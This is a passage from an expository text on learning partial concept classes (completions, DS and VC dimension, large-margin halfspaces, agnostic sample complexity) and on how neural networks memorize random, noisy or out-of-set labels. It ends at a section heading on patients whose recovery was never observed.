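Pabbaraju proves that the same trick works for a much harder partial class that has no learnable completion with the labels 0 and 1. The proof shows that the completed class has DS dimension 1, where the DS dimension plays the role of the VC dimension when there are many labels. This would be useless as an annotation scheme, because an annotator would have to know the target function to choose the right label, and that label would reveal the whole function.

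### Learning without a completion

Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as with ordinary classes, and their proof does not assign labels to the undefined points (⋆).

Suppose the learner has $n$ labeled examples and has to predict the label of one new input. It lists every way that the functions in $H$ defined on all $n+1$ inputs can label them with 0s and 1s. The list is an ordinary class on $n+1$ inputs, and its VC dimension is at most the VC dimension $d$ of $H$. In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a method for ordinary classes that predicts one hidden label from all the others. If we hide each of the $n+1$ labels in turn, the method gets at most $d$ of them wrong on average. The new input comes from the same source as the examples, so it is as likely as any of them to be one the method gets wrong, and the expected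 error on it is at most $d/(n+1)$. With $d=1$ and 99 examples, the bound is 1%.

This learner goes back to the training data for every new input, much as a nearest-neighbor method does. Its answers to all possible inputs form an ordinary function, but the functions it can produce may become more complex as the training set grows. For some classes of VC dimension 1, this is unavoidable, because any successful learner must be able to output a set of ordinary functions with infinite VC dimension.

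### A class of VC dimension 1 with no simple completion

The answer to the 2019 question is a construction from graph theory. A biclique consists of two separate groups of vertices with an edge between every vertex in the left group and every vertex in the right group. Take a graph and divide its edges among $n$ bicliques so that each edge belongs to exactly one. Each biclique becomes an input, and each vertex $v$ becomes a partial concept:

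$$c_v(i)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } v \text{ is in the left group of biclique } i,\\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is in the right group},\\ \star & \text{if } v \text{ is in neither.}\end{cases}$$

For example, in a triangle with vertices $a$, $b$ and $c$, let the first biclique have $a$ on the left and $b$ and $c$ on the right, and let the second have $b$ on the left and $c$ on the right. The three functions are then $(0,\star)$ for $a$, $(1,0)$ for $b$ and $(1,1)$ for $c$.

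A class built this way cannot shatter two inputs. To do so, it would need a vertex $u$ with pattern 00 and a vertex $v$ with pattern 11. Then $u$ would be on the left and $v$ on the right in both bicliques, and the edge between them would belong to both, which we ruled out. So the VC dimension is 1.

However we fill the gaps, two vertices joined by an edge still get different functions, because they are on opposite sides of some biclique and their functions have different defined values there. If we treat each completed function as a color, neighboring vertices always get different colors, so the completed class must contain at least as many functions as the graph needs colors, which is three for the triangle. A graph that needs an enormous number of colors but has few bicliques would therefore make every completion enormous. Every completion would also have a large VC dimension, because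 by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, an ordinary class of VC dimension $D$ on $n$ inputs has at most about $n^D$ functions.

Such graphs came from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something when each holds only part of the input. In the relevant problem, both parties know a graph. One holds a clique, a set of vertices with edges between all of them, and the other holds an independent set, which has no edges inside it. They want to know whether the two sets share a vertex. Göös found in 2015 that, for some graphs with $N$ vertices, a proof that the sets share no vertex takes more than any constant multiple of $\log N$ bits. Others strengthened this result, and a series of reductions turns it into graphs with $n$ bicliques that need at least

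$$n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$$

colors, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Every completion of the corresponding class then has a VC dimension of at least $(\log n)^{1-o(1)}$. To get a single class for which this is infinite, Alon and colleagues put a copy for each $n$ side by side and make every function undefined outside its own copy. The VC dimension of the partial class is still 1.

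The growth is slow, though. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, and the VC dimension becomes infinite only on infinite domains. On a domain of $n$ inputs, every partial class of VC dimension $d$ has a completion with at most $n^{O(d\log n)}$ functions. This bound is quasipolynomial: it grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly than $2^n$.

The proof fills in a function by going through the inputs in a fixed order and keeping a list of candidate functions, which starts as all of $H$. At each input, we compare the candidates that output 0 there with those that output 1, and guess the label whose candidates shatter more sets. If the function we are completing is undefined at this input or agrees with the guess, we write down the guess and leave the list alone. If it disagrees, we write down its own label and keep only the candidates that output that label there.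 Each such correction at least halves the number of sets that the list shatters.

With 1,000 inputs and $d=1$, the list shatters at most 1,001 sets at the start, counting the empty set, and always at least one, so there are at most nine corrections. Their positions determine the whole completed function, so there are at most about $3\times10^{21}$ completed functions, out of about $10^{301}$ binary functions on 1,000 inputs. The completion's VC dimension is therefore at most 71. An ordinary class of VC dimension 1 would have at most 1,001 functions. The value this procedure substitutes for a ⋆ depends on the target's labels at earlier inputs, so an annotator could not choose it by looking at that input alone.

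### The failure of empirical risk minimization

In the standard theory, empirical risk minimization can learn any class of finite VC dimension. This does not carry over to partial classes.

A learner that must choose a function from $H$ fails on a variant of the 0/⋆ example. Let $H$ contain the functions that are 0 on exactly half of the $n$ inputs and ⋆ on the other half. The function that is 0 everywhere makes no errors, but it is not in $H$. Answering ⋆ on a defined input counts as an error, so the learner must find out which inputs the target is defined on, and this takes on the order of $n$ examples.

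We might instead choose a function from a suitable class of ordinary functions, such as the class here that contains only "always 0". Alon and colleagues prove that there is a partial class of VC dimension 1 for which every such class can fail. Their example is the class from the graph construction with the function that is 0 everywhere added to it.

- If it is not a completion, there is some finite dataset that a function in $H$ fits and no function in the ordinary class does. If the inputs come from that dataset, the learner's error can never fall below one over the number of distinct examples in it.
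- If it is a completion, its VC dimension is infinite, so it shatters sets of every size. Suppose the learner gets $m$ examples from a shattered set of $100m$ inputs whose correct labels are all 0. Some function in the class is 0 on the examples and 1 on the rest of the set. It makes no training errors, but it is wrong on at least 99% of the inputs.

The second case assumes that the learner picks a terrible function from the many that fit the data perfectly. This is possible because empirical risk minimization does not specify how to choose among them. A learner that chooses sensibly might do well, so the theorem does not imply that a neural network, for instance, would fail on such a task.

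### When writing 0 is safe

The rule about a shared third label implies that if both $H$ and the class of its supports have finite VC dimension, then replacing every ⋆ by 0 gives a completion whose VC dimension is at most a constant times the sum of the two. So filling the gaps with 0 keeps a learnable class learnable if the sets of points where its functions are undefined also form a learnable class.

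This is often true of questions with a false presupposition. Whether France has a king doesn't depend on where we draw the line for baldness, so every candidate definition of "bald" is undefined for the same non-existent people. Likewise, in the threshold example, no input above 0.7 has an answer, whichever threshold is correct. The completed functions in that example are easy to learn, and filling the gaps with 0 did damage only because the program was limited to thresholds. The theorems in this section cover a worse case, in which the completed class is too complex to learn even when the learner may use any function.

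Some classes have good completions for geometric reasons. One example is the class of all partial functions on a $k$-dimensional ball whose 0s and 1s are at least $\gamma$ apart. Alon and colleagues divide the ball into cells less than $\gamma$ across. No cell can contain both a 0 and a 1, so they give the whole cell whichever label occurs in it. The VC dimension of the partial class is the number of points that fit into the ball at least $\gamma$ apart. The VC dimension of the completion is the number that fit at least $\gamma/2$ apart, which for a fixed $k$ is larger by at most a constant factor.

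### Halfspaces with a margin

The graph construction is artificial, and Alon and colleagues wanted a natural example. They suggested halfspaces with a margin, a standard topic in machine learning. Inputs are points $x$ on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and each unit vector $w$ defines a partial concept:

$$h_w(x)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \langle w,x\rangle\ge\gamma,\\ -1 & \text{if } \langle w,x\rangle\le-\gamma,\\ \star & \text{if } -\gamma<\langle w,x\rangle<\gamma.\end{cases}$$

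Here $\langle w,x\rangle$ is the inner product, and the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ for convenience. The function is undefined on a strip around its boundary, and the strip moves when the boundary moves. Baum and Lang's blurs between a 5 and a 7 would fall in such a strip.

Ordinary halfspaces of this kind have VC dimension $d$, so learning them takes more and more data as the dimension grows. The margin removes this dependence, as we can see from the perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s. It keeps a vector $v$, starting at zero, and predicts the sign of $\langle v,x\rangle$. When it gets an input $x$ with label $y$ wrong, it adds $yx$ to $v$. Each mistake raises $\langle v,w\rangle$ by at least $\gamma$ and raises the squared length of $v$ by at most 1. After $k$ mistakes, therefore,

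$$k\gamma \;\le\; \langle v,w\rangle \;\le\; \|v\| \;\le\; \sqrt{k},$$

which gives $k\le 1/\gamma^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes in any number of dimensions.

This argument bounds the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when inputs arrive one at a time and the learner must predict each label before seeing it. The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, because the adversary can present a shattered set and declare every prediction wrong. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the interval where the threshold might still lie. For halfspaces with margin $\gamma$, both dimensions are at most $1/\gamma^2$.

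The obvious completion, for each function, labels points inside the strip by the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. This gives back the ordinary halfspaces and their VC dimension of $d$. Alon and colleagues tried other geometric completions, but the VC dimension always depended on $d$, so they posed as an open question whether any completion avoids this dependence.

Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025) answered half of it in *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces*. They proved that every completion has a Littlestone dimension of at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log d}$, which grows without limit as $d$ increases. Their proof uses a limit on how consistent a learner can be. Suppose we run a learner many times on fresh data from the same source and want its output to come almost always from a short list of accurate functions. For an ordinary class of Littlestone dimension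 $L$, a list of length $2^{O(L^2)}$ is enough at any fixed accuracy. They show that halfspaces with a margin need a list of at least $d/2+1$ functions, and comparing the two lengths gives the bound.

The proof of the lower bound on the list's size is topological. Each function that the learner might output defines a region of the sphere, made up of the directions $w$ for which the function is accurate and comes up reasonably often. These regions cover the sphere. None of them contains two opposite points, because the targets $w$ and $-w$ disagree on every input where they are defined, so no function can be accurate for both. A version of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem then implies that some point lies in at least $d/2+1$ regions. When the target is that point, the learner has at least $d/2+1$ different outputs that come up often.

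The VC dimension version of the question was still open in April 2025. Bourneuf, Kiladjian and Thomassé (2026), in *Ramsey Obstructions to Disambiguation*, settled it that September by showing that, for any fixed margin, the VC dimension of every completion grows without limit as the dimension of the space rises. They suggested approaches from Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in every coloring of a large enough structure, and ChatGPT found the proofs.

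The proof works on a grid that wraps around in every direction. It treats a completion as a coloring that gives each pair of points the color 0 or 1, where nearby pairs must be 0, nearly opposite pairs must be 1, and all others are free. By a recent Ramsey theorem of Pálvölgyi, any such coloring contains a large part in which the color depends only on how far apart the two points are in each coordinate. Among the combinations of distances with color 0, the proof picks one with the largest total. Tripling the distance in any coordinate that isn't yet at its maximum must then change the color to 1. There are many such coordinates, and each can be used independently to change the color, so the completion shatters a set with one point for each of them. The result then carries over from the grid to the sphere.

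A third label would therefore not help with this class either. If the supports of the margin functions had a VC dimension that stayed bounded as $d$ grew, then labeling every strip 0 would give a completion with bounded VC dimension, but no such completion exists. In the worst case, a learner that must also say "undefined" inside the strip needs more and more data as the dimension rises, although the data needed by a learner that never has to deal with the strip does not grow with the dimension.

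None of this makes large-margin classification hard in practice. A support vector machine finds the halfspace with the widest margin among those that fit the data. The class of halfspaces has VC dimension $d$, but maximizing the margin lets the machine learn from a number of examples that doesn't depend on $d$. The known lower bound for the Littlestone dimension is also tiny at realistic sizes, since $\sqrt{\ln d}$ is less than 4 in a million dimensions. Bourneuf and colleagues give no rate for the VC dimension.

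They also show that a partial class needs little structure for all its completions to be complex. In one of their constructions, whenever two functions are both defined on the same two inputs, all four values are equal. This class has Littlestone dimension 1, so an online learner makes at most one mistake, but every completion has infinite VC dimension.

### Completions that are allowed some errors

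A completion has to match every defined value exactly, and most of the difficulty comes from this requirement. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, relax it. Given $n$ inputs, they look for a set of ordinary functions such that every partial concept in $H$ agrees with one of them except on at most $\varepsilon n$ of the inputs where it is defined. They prove that there is always such a set with at most

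$$(1/\varepsilon)^{c\,d\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

functions, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$ and $c$ is a constant. The bound does not depend on $n$. It is also the best possible, apart from the constant in the exponent. If $\varepsilon$ is just below $1/n$, no errors are allowed, and the bound becomes the quasipolynomial one for exact completions.

So if a few errors are acceptable, a small set of ordinary functions can approximate a partial class on any given list of inputs. But the set of functions depends on the list, and the theorem counts every input equally, so all the errors might fall on the inputs that a user cares about most. We could give those inputs more weight by repeating them in the list, but then we would need a different set of functions for each weighting, and a learner doesn't know in advance how its inputs will be distributed.

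Without this freedom to adapt, approximation doesn't help. The 2021 paper by Alon and colleagues shows that if a partial class $H$ has no completion of finite VC dimension, then for any ordinary class of finite VC dimension, there is a dataset labeled by some function in $H$ on which every function in the ordinary class gets nearly half of the labels wrong, or more.

### What the theory guarantees when no-answer inputs are in the data

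So far, we have assumed that the learner never sees an input where the target is undefined. The agnostic model drops this assumption. The data can come from any source of inputs labeled 0 or 1, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best function in $H$. This covers a dataset in which someone has filled in labels for inputs that have no correct answer.

Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, found how many examples this takes. With a number on the order of

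$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

a learner can, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output an ordinary function whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best function in $H$. This is the same as for ordinary classes, and it removes a factor of $\log^2(d/\varepsilon)$ from the previous bound. Since empirical risk minimization can fail here, Zou constructs a different learner, and the analysis uses the approximate completions just described.

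The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because in this model ⋆ counts as an error whatever the recorded label is. Some such rule is necessary, because if ⋆ never counted as an error, a function undefined everywhere would be perfect, and "nearly as good as the best function in $H$" could mean nothing. But the rule also penalizes the true target for being undefined exactly where it should be.

Suppose that 10% of the inputs have no answer, that someone has given each of them a 0 or a 1, and that the target $h^*$ is right on all the others. Its error in this model is

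$$0.90\times 0 + 0.10\times 1 = 0.10.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner's function $\hat h$ is guaranteed an error of at most 0.11. As before, write $e(\hat h)$ for its error on defined inputs and $d(\hat h)$ for its disagreement with the filled-in labels. Then

$$0.90\,e(\hat h)+0.10\,d(\hat h)\le 0.11.$$

The filled-in labels might be easy to predict, in which case $d(\hat h)$ could be 0. All we can conclude about the defined inputs is that

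$$e(\hat h)\le\frac{0.10+0.01}{0.90}\approx 12\%.$$

For a general share $q$ of no-answer inputs, the bound is $(q+\varepsilon)/(1-q)$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this approaches the $q/(1-q)$ we found for empirical risk minimization over ordinary classes, so allowing the target to be undefined has not improved the worst case.

The learner can lose this much. Suppose $H$ also contains a function $g$ that matches all the filled-in labels but is wrong on one in nine of the defined inputs. The error of $g$ is $0.90\times\frac19=0.10$, the same as that of $h^*$, so a learner that meets the guarantee may output $g$. Whether a class contains such a function depends on the convention and the task. In the threshold example, it would do no harm if 10% of inputs had no answer.

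If fair coin flips decide the filled-in labels, $d(\hat h)$ is 0.5 and the bound on defined inputs falls to $(0.11-0.05)/0.90$, or about 7%. Dropping the no-answer inputs works much better, because the remaining data satisfy the assumptions of the basic model and the learner can get its error on defined inputs down to 1%. According to Zou, that model needs on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 1/100 of the agnostic number, ignoring constants, even though the guarantee is twelve times as strong.

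## What neural networks do with labels they can only memorize

A flexible model can learn a convention such as "if undefined, write 0" like any other pattern. But when a coin flip decides a label, no other example in the dataset helps to predict it, so a model can reproduce it only by memorizing the label of that one input. The theory so far explains little about what happens then, because many functions fit the same data and the theory doesn't determine which one a model will learn. For neural networks, most of what we know comes from experiments.

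A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums. Training by gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each of which slightly lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Training often lasts hundreds of epochs, so it repeats each arbitrary label hundreds of times.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how easily networks memorize in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes, then trained an image network with 1.6 million weights, using the same settings as for the real labels. The network matched 100% of the random labels. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing, while the same network trained on the real labels scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset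 with 1,000 classes, a network matched 95.20% of about a million random labels. Random labels lengthened training only by a small factor.

They also proved that a network with two layers and $2n+d$ weights can give any labels to any $n$ different inputs with $d$ coordinates. We can choose a direction along which no two inputs have the same position, and order the inputs along it. For each input, we add a hinge function, which is zero up to a point between that input and the previous one, then rises in a straight line. Only the first hinge affects the output on the first input, so we can scale it to produce the first label. We then scale the second hinge to produce the second label, which leaves the first unchanged, and repeat this for each remaining input. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of what the network had.

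If a network can fit every possible labeling of 50,000 inputs, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, so guarantees based on VC dimension give no useful bound on its error when it is trained on only 50,000 examples. Yet such a network predicts well on new inputs when it is trained on real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the random-label results to mean that the success of these networks can't come from a simple model class. Something about the training procedure and the data must lead the network to a good function among the many it could represent.

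Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fit every label, and their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. So a network can learn from the intact labels while it memorizes the rest.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

A small model shows why networks tend to learn common patterns before exceptions. Suppose each of $n$ training examples has a feature $s_i=\pm1$ that predicts its label, and another feature that no other example has. The model's output is

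$$f(x_i) = a\,s_i + b_i,$$

with one shared weight $a$ and a private weight $b_i$ for each example, all starting at zero. The labels are $y_i=s_i$, except that we flip 10% of them. If the loss is half the average squared error, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac1n\sum_i \big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)s_i,\qquad \frac{db_i}{dt}=\frac1n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big).$$

Every example changes $a$, and at the start nine in ten change it in the same direction, but only one example changes each private weight $b_i$. So $a$ quickly settles near 0.8, the average of $y_i s_i$, and at that point the model gives even the flipped examples their original, correct labels. The private weights take about $n$ times as long to settle. With 1,000 examples, $a$ comes within 5% of its final value after 3 units of time, but the model doesn't start to reproduce the flipped labels until about 590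 units.

The shared weight hardly moves during this second phase, so a new input without any of the private features still gets the right answer. In a real network, though, similar inputs share features. Take a new input that has the same $s$ as a flipped example and a fraction $c$ of its private feature. Its output, measured in the direction of the correct label, is

$$0.8-1.8\,c,$$

which is wrong once $c$ exceeds 0.44. Memorizing an exception therefore also changes the answers for inputs that resemble it closely enough.

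Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) saw this order in real networks in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fit the training set, then declined as the network fit the random labels. They also counted the images for which an invisibly small change (at most 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) altered the network's answer. This count rose sharply as the network fit the random labels, which suggests that its function had become more intricate around ordinary images as well.

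*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) cites a theoretical result that is consistent with the small model. Networks whose layers are all linear learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fit noise late.

Arpit and colleagues report two other findings that bear on how much spillover to expect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorization considerably without hurting accuracy on real data. On MNIST, the network had to be larger to reach the best accuracy when the training set contained noise. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing the rest of its function, as the argument about flexible classes would predict. But with random labels on CIFAR-10, they found no relation between network size and accuracy.

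### Language models that learn a rule and its exceptions

*Reason to Rote* (2025) tested whether language models behave in the same way by training them on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. The models first learned to add, and only later memorized the wrong answers. By the end, much like the small model, they got almost all of the correct training sums and new sums right, and reproduced almost all of the wrong answers.

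*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order, also on arithmetic. Its networks reached 100% training accuracy quickly but improved on new problems only much later, a delay known as grokking. They memorized the wrong labels faster than the correct ones, especially when wrong labels were rare. One possible reason is that networks learn a shared rule first only when it is easy to find, and some rules are harder to find than the individual answers are to memorize.

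The finding that one network can hold both a rule and its exceptions has held up, but networks do not always learn the rule first. This matters for early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on fresh examples peaks, before the network memorizes the noise. In the grokking case, a network whose training ended soon after it fit its training set would have memorized the wrong labels without learning the rule. Both studies used questions with correct answers, so their wrong labels are label noise in the strict sense. Fine-tuning a language model on facts that are new to it raises separate problems, which a later section covers.

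### What a network still learns from random labels

A network can learn something useful even from a dataset whose labels are all random. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels and then on 25,000 other photographs with real labels. In many settings, these networks learned the real labels faster than networks trained from scratch, even after the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size.

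They traced much of the gain to the first layer, whose weights come to vary most along directions related to those in which the images vary. For inputs from a centered Gaussian distribution, they proved an exact version of this by symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights favor any direction, so only the inputs can make one direction different from another. On average, the trained weights must therefore have the same axes of variation as the inputs.

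It should therefore be possible to get the benefit without any labels. To test this, the researchers built starting weights for three layers directly from the statistics of the images. After 100 training steps on real labels, the network scored 40% on new images, compared with 31% from an ordinary start. After 1,000 steps, the scores were 56% and 53%. The result matched that of copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels.

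In some settings, training on random labels also slowed the second stage, when the network trained on real labels, because neurons in the later layers had specialized in the memorized examples and stayed inactive on new ones. The effect was smaller in wider networks. In the two runs that Maennel and colleagues use as their main example, random-label training sped up the second stage in one and slowed it in the other, but it lowered final accuracy on real labels in both. These networks saw random labels first and real ones later, while a dataset with no-answer inputs mixes the two. Still, the experiments suggest that a no-answer input can shape a network's features through its appearance alone, whatever label it carries.

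### Low test error and high vulnerability

Theorists use the term "benign overfitting" for cases where a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still does well on new inputs. Such a model can still be wrong on many inputs close to the typical ones. An input is vulnerable if changing it by at most some small distance $\rho$ can produce a wrong answer, and the changed input is called an adversarial example.

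Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that memorized noise can cause this. Divide the inputs into regions so small that any two inputs in a region are within $\rho$ of each other, and suppose that all the inputs in a region have the same correct answer. If a region contains one training example with a flipped label, and the network fits that label, then every input in the region is vulnerable, because a change of at most $\rho$ turns it into the flipped example. Now let a region have probability $p$, and suppose each of $m$ training labels flips with probability $\eta$. The chance that the region contains no flipped example is

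$$(1-\eta p)^m \le e^{-\eta p m}.$$

With 100 equally likely regions, 5% flipped labels and 20,000 examples, the chance that a given region contains no flipped example is at most $e^{-10}$, and the chance that any of the 100 regions contains none is below 0.5%. Every input is therefore almost certainly vulnerable. The test error can still be close to zero if the network is wrong only in tiny neighborhoods around the flipped examples.

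Sanyal and colleagues illustrated this with two MNIST images, a "0" and a "1". They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image or the other, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the examples were too similar for the network to memorize the flipped ones, and test error and adversarial vulnerability stayed low. When the noise was strong, the network fit every label, and for some proportions of flipped labels its vulnerability jumped while its test error stayed near zero. Most of the adversarial examples lay near flipped training examples, as the argument implies.

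Another experiment used adversarial training, in which the network practices on inputs altered to fool it. On the full MNIST dataset with 15% of the labels randomized, a network trained this way missed 997 training labels, of which 994 were among the randomized ones. It must still have fit roughly seven out of eight of the wrong labels, since MNIST has 60,000 training images and about 8,100 of them would have had wrong labels.

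Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption that each region has a single correct answer. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover all possible inputs. If the number of examples is at least

$$\frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, any model that fits all the labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. The trouble is the size of $N$. For MNIST, they estimate that the theorem needs more than $10^{784}$ examples, while the effect already appears in networks trained on 50,000.

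Paleka and Sanyal prove that no better bound holds for every model and every source of inputs. In high dimensions, training examples can be so far apart that some model fits an enormous number of flipped labels with hardly any vulnerable inputs. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend more on how they fit exceptions. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that all lie on a line in a plane. Around a flipped example, the region where the network answers wrongly is shaped like a T whose foot touches the line only at that example. The head of the T lies close to many other inputs on the line, so the network classifies them correctly but a small step off the line can lead to a wrong answer.

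The kind of label noise also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong after a majority vote. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on the original labels, while the same share of uniformly random errors clearly reduced robustness. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. Paleka and Sanyal also constructed an example in which uniform errors make any model that fits them vulnerable, but the same number of errors among rare, scattered inputs still allows a fairly robust model.

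Memorizing arbitrary labels should do the most harm when the inputs without correct answers are close to inputs that have them. A question about a king who doesn't exist may be far from any question with an answer, but a man of 180 cm, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not, is very close to men who are clearly tall. If a network memorizes labels assigned to borderline men by coin flip, a centimeter's difference in height may change its answers for some clearly tall men.

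The phrase "benign overfitting" can also mislead about ordinary accuracy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, test error rose steadily as label noise increased, though Paleka and Sanyal cite them for the claim that networks memorize large amounts of label noise without more test error. In *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.85% to 74.17% when 20% of the training labels were wrong, and to 62.38% when 40% were wrong.

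### Images that belong to none of the classes

Those percentages are for photographs that belong to one of the ten classes. Open-set label noise is closer to the case of inputs with no correct answer, because its images belong to none of the classes, like the zoo map labeled "cat".

*Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* replaced 40% of the training photographs in CIFAR-10 with outside images and kept the labels. Accuracy fell to 62.92% with images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, and to 56.44% with photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-100 images did about as much harm as 40% ordinary label errors, and the house numbers did more, although some of the loss must come from having fewer real training photographs. The paper also tested a way to detect the outside images automatically. With a reduced version of this method, removing the suspicious images from the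 CIFAR-100 mixture gave 68.40% accuracy, and moving them to an eleventh class called "unknown" gave 73.11%. The detector made mistakes, so neither figure shows what perfect detection would achieve.

Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, also replaced 40% of the photographs with images from CIFAR-100, but their network still scored 88.45%. With 40% ordinary label errors, it scored 77.55%. The 2018 network had far fewer layers and was trained without the usual random shifts and flips. These differences may partly explain why it did so much worse, and why images from CIFAR-100 hurt it about as much as ordinary errors did.

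The small model shows why outside images can be a milder problem than flipped labels. Flipping 10% of the ordinary labels lowered the shared weight $a$ from 1 to 0.8, because fitting each flipped example pushed $a$ down. An outside image without the shared feature has $s_i=0$, so it has no effect on $a$, and the model fits its label using only the image's private weight. If an outside image does have the shared feature, as one that resembles a class might, fitting its label also changes $a$.

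### Fixed and changing random labels

Wei and colleagues also added outside images to the full training set instead of replacing photographs. They took these from a collection of 300,000 random images, from which they had removed anything in the CIFAR classes, and gave each one a fixed random label. A small set of outside images reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the harm disappeared as the set grew. Randomly labeled images that belonged to the ten classes reduced accuracy at every set size. When 40% of the labels on the ordinary photographs were wrong, adding a large set of outside images raised accuracy above that of training without them.

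They explain this by capacity, because the more arbitrary labels a network has to memorize, the longer it takes to memorize the wrong labels on ordinary photographs. Repetition may matter as much. Each training step used 128 outside images, whatever the size of the set, for a total of about 10 million over the run. The network saw each image about 33 times with the full collection, but with only 10,000 images it would have seen each one 1,000 times and had far more opportunity to memorize it.

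Wei and colleagues then made memorization impossible by drawing a new random label for every outside image in every epoch. With changing labels, 50,000 outside images worked about as well as the full 300,000. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of faulty training data.

| Fault in the ordinary training data | Test accuracy, plain training | Test accuracy, with added outside images and changing labels |
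|---|---|---|
| 20% random label errors | 86.93% | 91.06% |
| 50% random label errors | 69.48% | 82.50% |
| 40% errors between similar classes, such as cat and dog | 78.34% | 90.00% |
| 40% of photographs replaced by CIFAR-100 images | 88.45% | 91.47% |

The difference between fixed and changing labels follows from the loss. These networks give each class $k$ a probability $p_k$ and pay $-\log p_y$ when the label is $y$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is

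$$p_k-\mathbf{1}\{k=y\},$$

where the indicator is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. If the label is fixed, the network can raise $p_y$ to nearly 1, and the gradient shrinks to nothing. The network has then memorized the label, and the image has little further effect on training. If the label changes, the average gradient is $p_k-1/10$, which is zero only when every class has a probability of 10%. Even there, each single step still pushes the score of the drawn class up with a force of 0.9 and each of the others down with a force of 0.1. The pushes cancel on average but never stop.

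The earlier calculation for coin-flip labels, in which a flexible model gives no-answer inputs a probability of one half, therefore describes labels that change during training better than fixed ones. If a label is chosen by one coin flip and kept for 200 epochs, a network that can recognize the input can learn it like any other label. Fixed labels should lead to even probabilities only if the network can't tell the inputs apart or training stops before it has memorized them.

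Comparing changing labels with outlier exposure separates the effect of the average push from the effect of its randomness. Outlier exposure trains the network directly toward equal probabilities on outside images, so the average push is the same as with changing labels, but without random draws. With 40% wrong labels on the ordinary photographs, accuracy was 77.87% with plain training, 78.12% with outlier exposure, and 86.29% with changing labels. Most of the gain from changing labels must therefore come from the randomness. Wei and colleagues think the constant disturbance keeps the network from settling into a solution that fits the wrong labels.

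A network seems to learn to be unsure about outside images from the average push. Wei and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 95% of ordinary photographs passed, and counted how many outside images also passed. When the ordinary labels were clean, about 30% of outside images passed after plain training, but only about 5% passed after training with either outlier exposure or changing labels. When 40% of the ordinary labels were wrong, 92% passed after plain training, 25% after outlier exposure and 13% after training with changing labels.

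These benefits depend on the outside images being unlike the ordinary ones. When Wei and colleagues blended outside images with images of the ten classes, the blends worked less well than pure outside images. Baum and Lang's pictures between a 5 and a 7 were blends of two ordinary images, so they would probably work even less well. The random labels were also independent of the images, and Wei and colleagues warn that results may differ if an outside image resembles the class whose label it carries. Annotators who guess will often produce such labels, since they will usually choose the digit that a blur looks most like.

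## Experiments that change only the labels of no-answer cases

In the experiments with outside images, adding or removing no-answer inputs often changed something else, such as how many ordinary photographs the network was trained on. A cleaner test keeps the inputs and the correct labels fixed, varies only how training treats the no-answer inputs, and compares the resulting models on inputs with and without a correct answer. Several recent studies of patients, court cases and defendants come close to this design, as do studies of small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity.

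### Patients whose recovery nobody could observe

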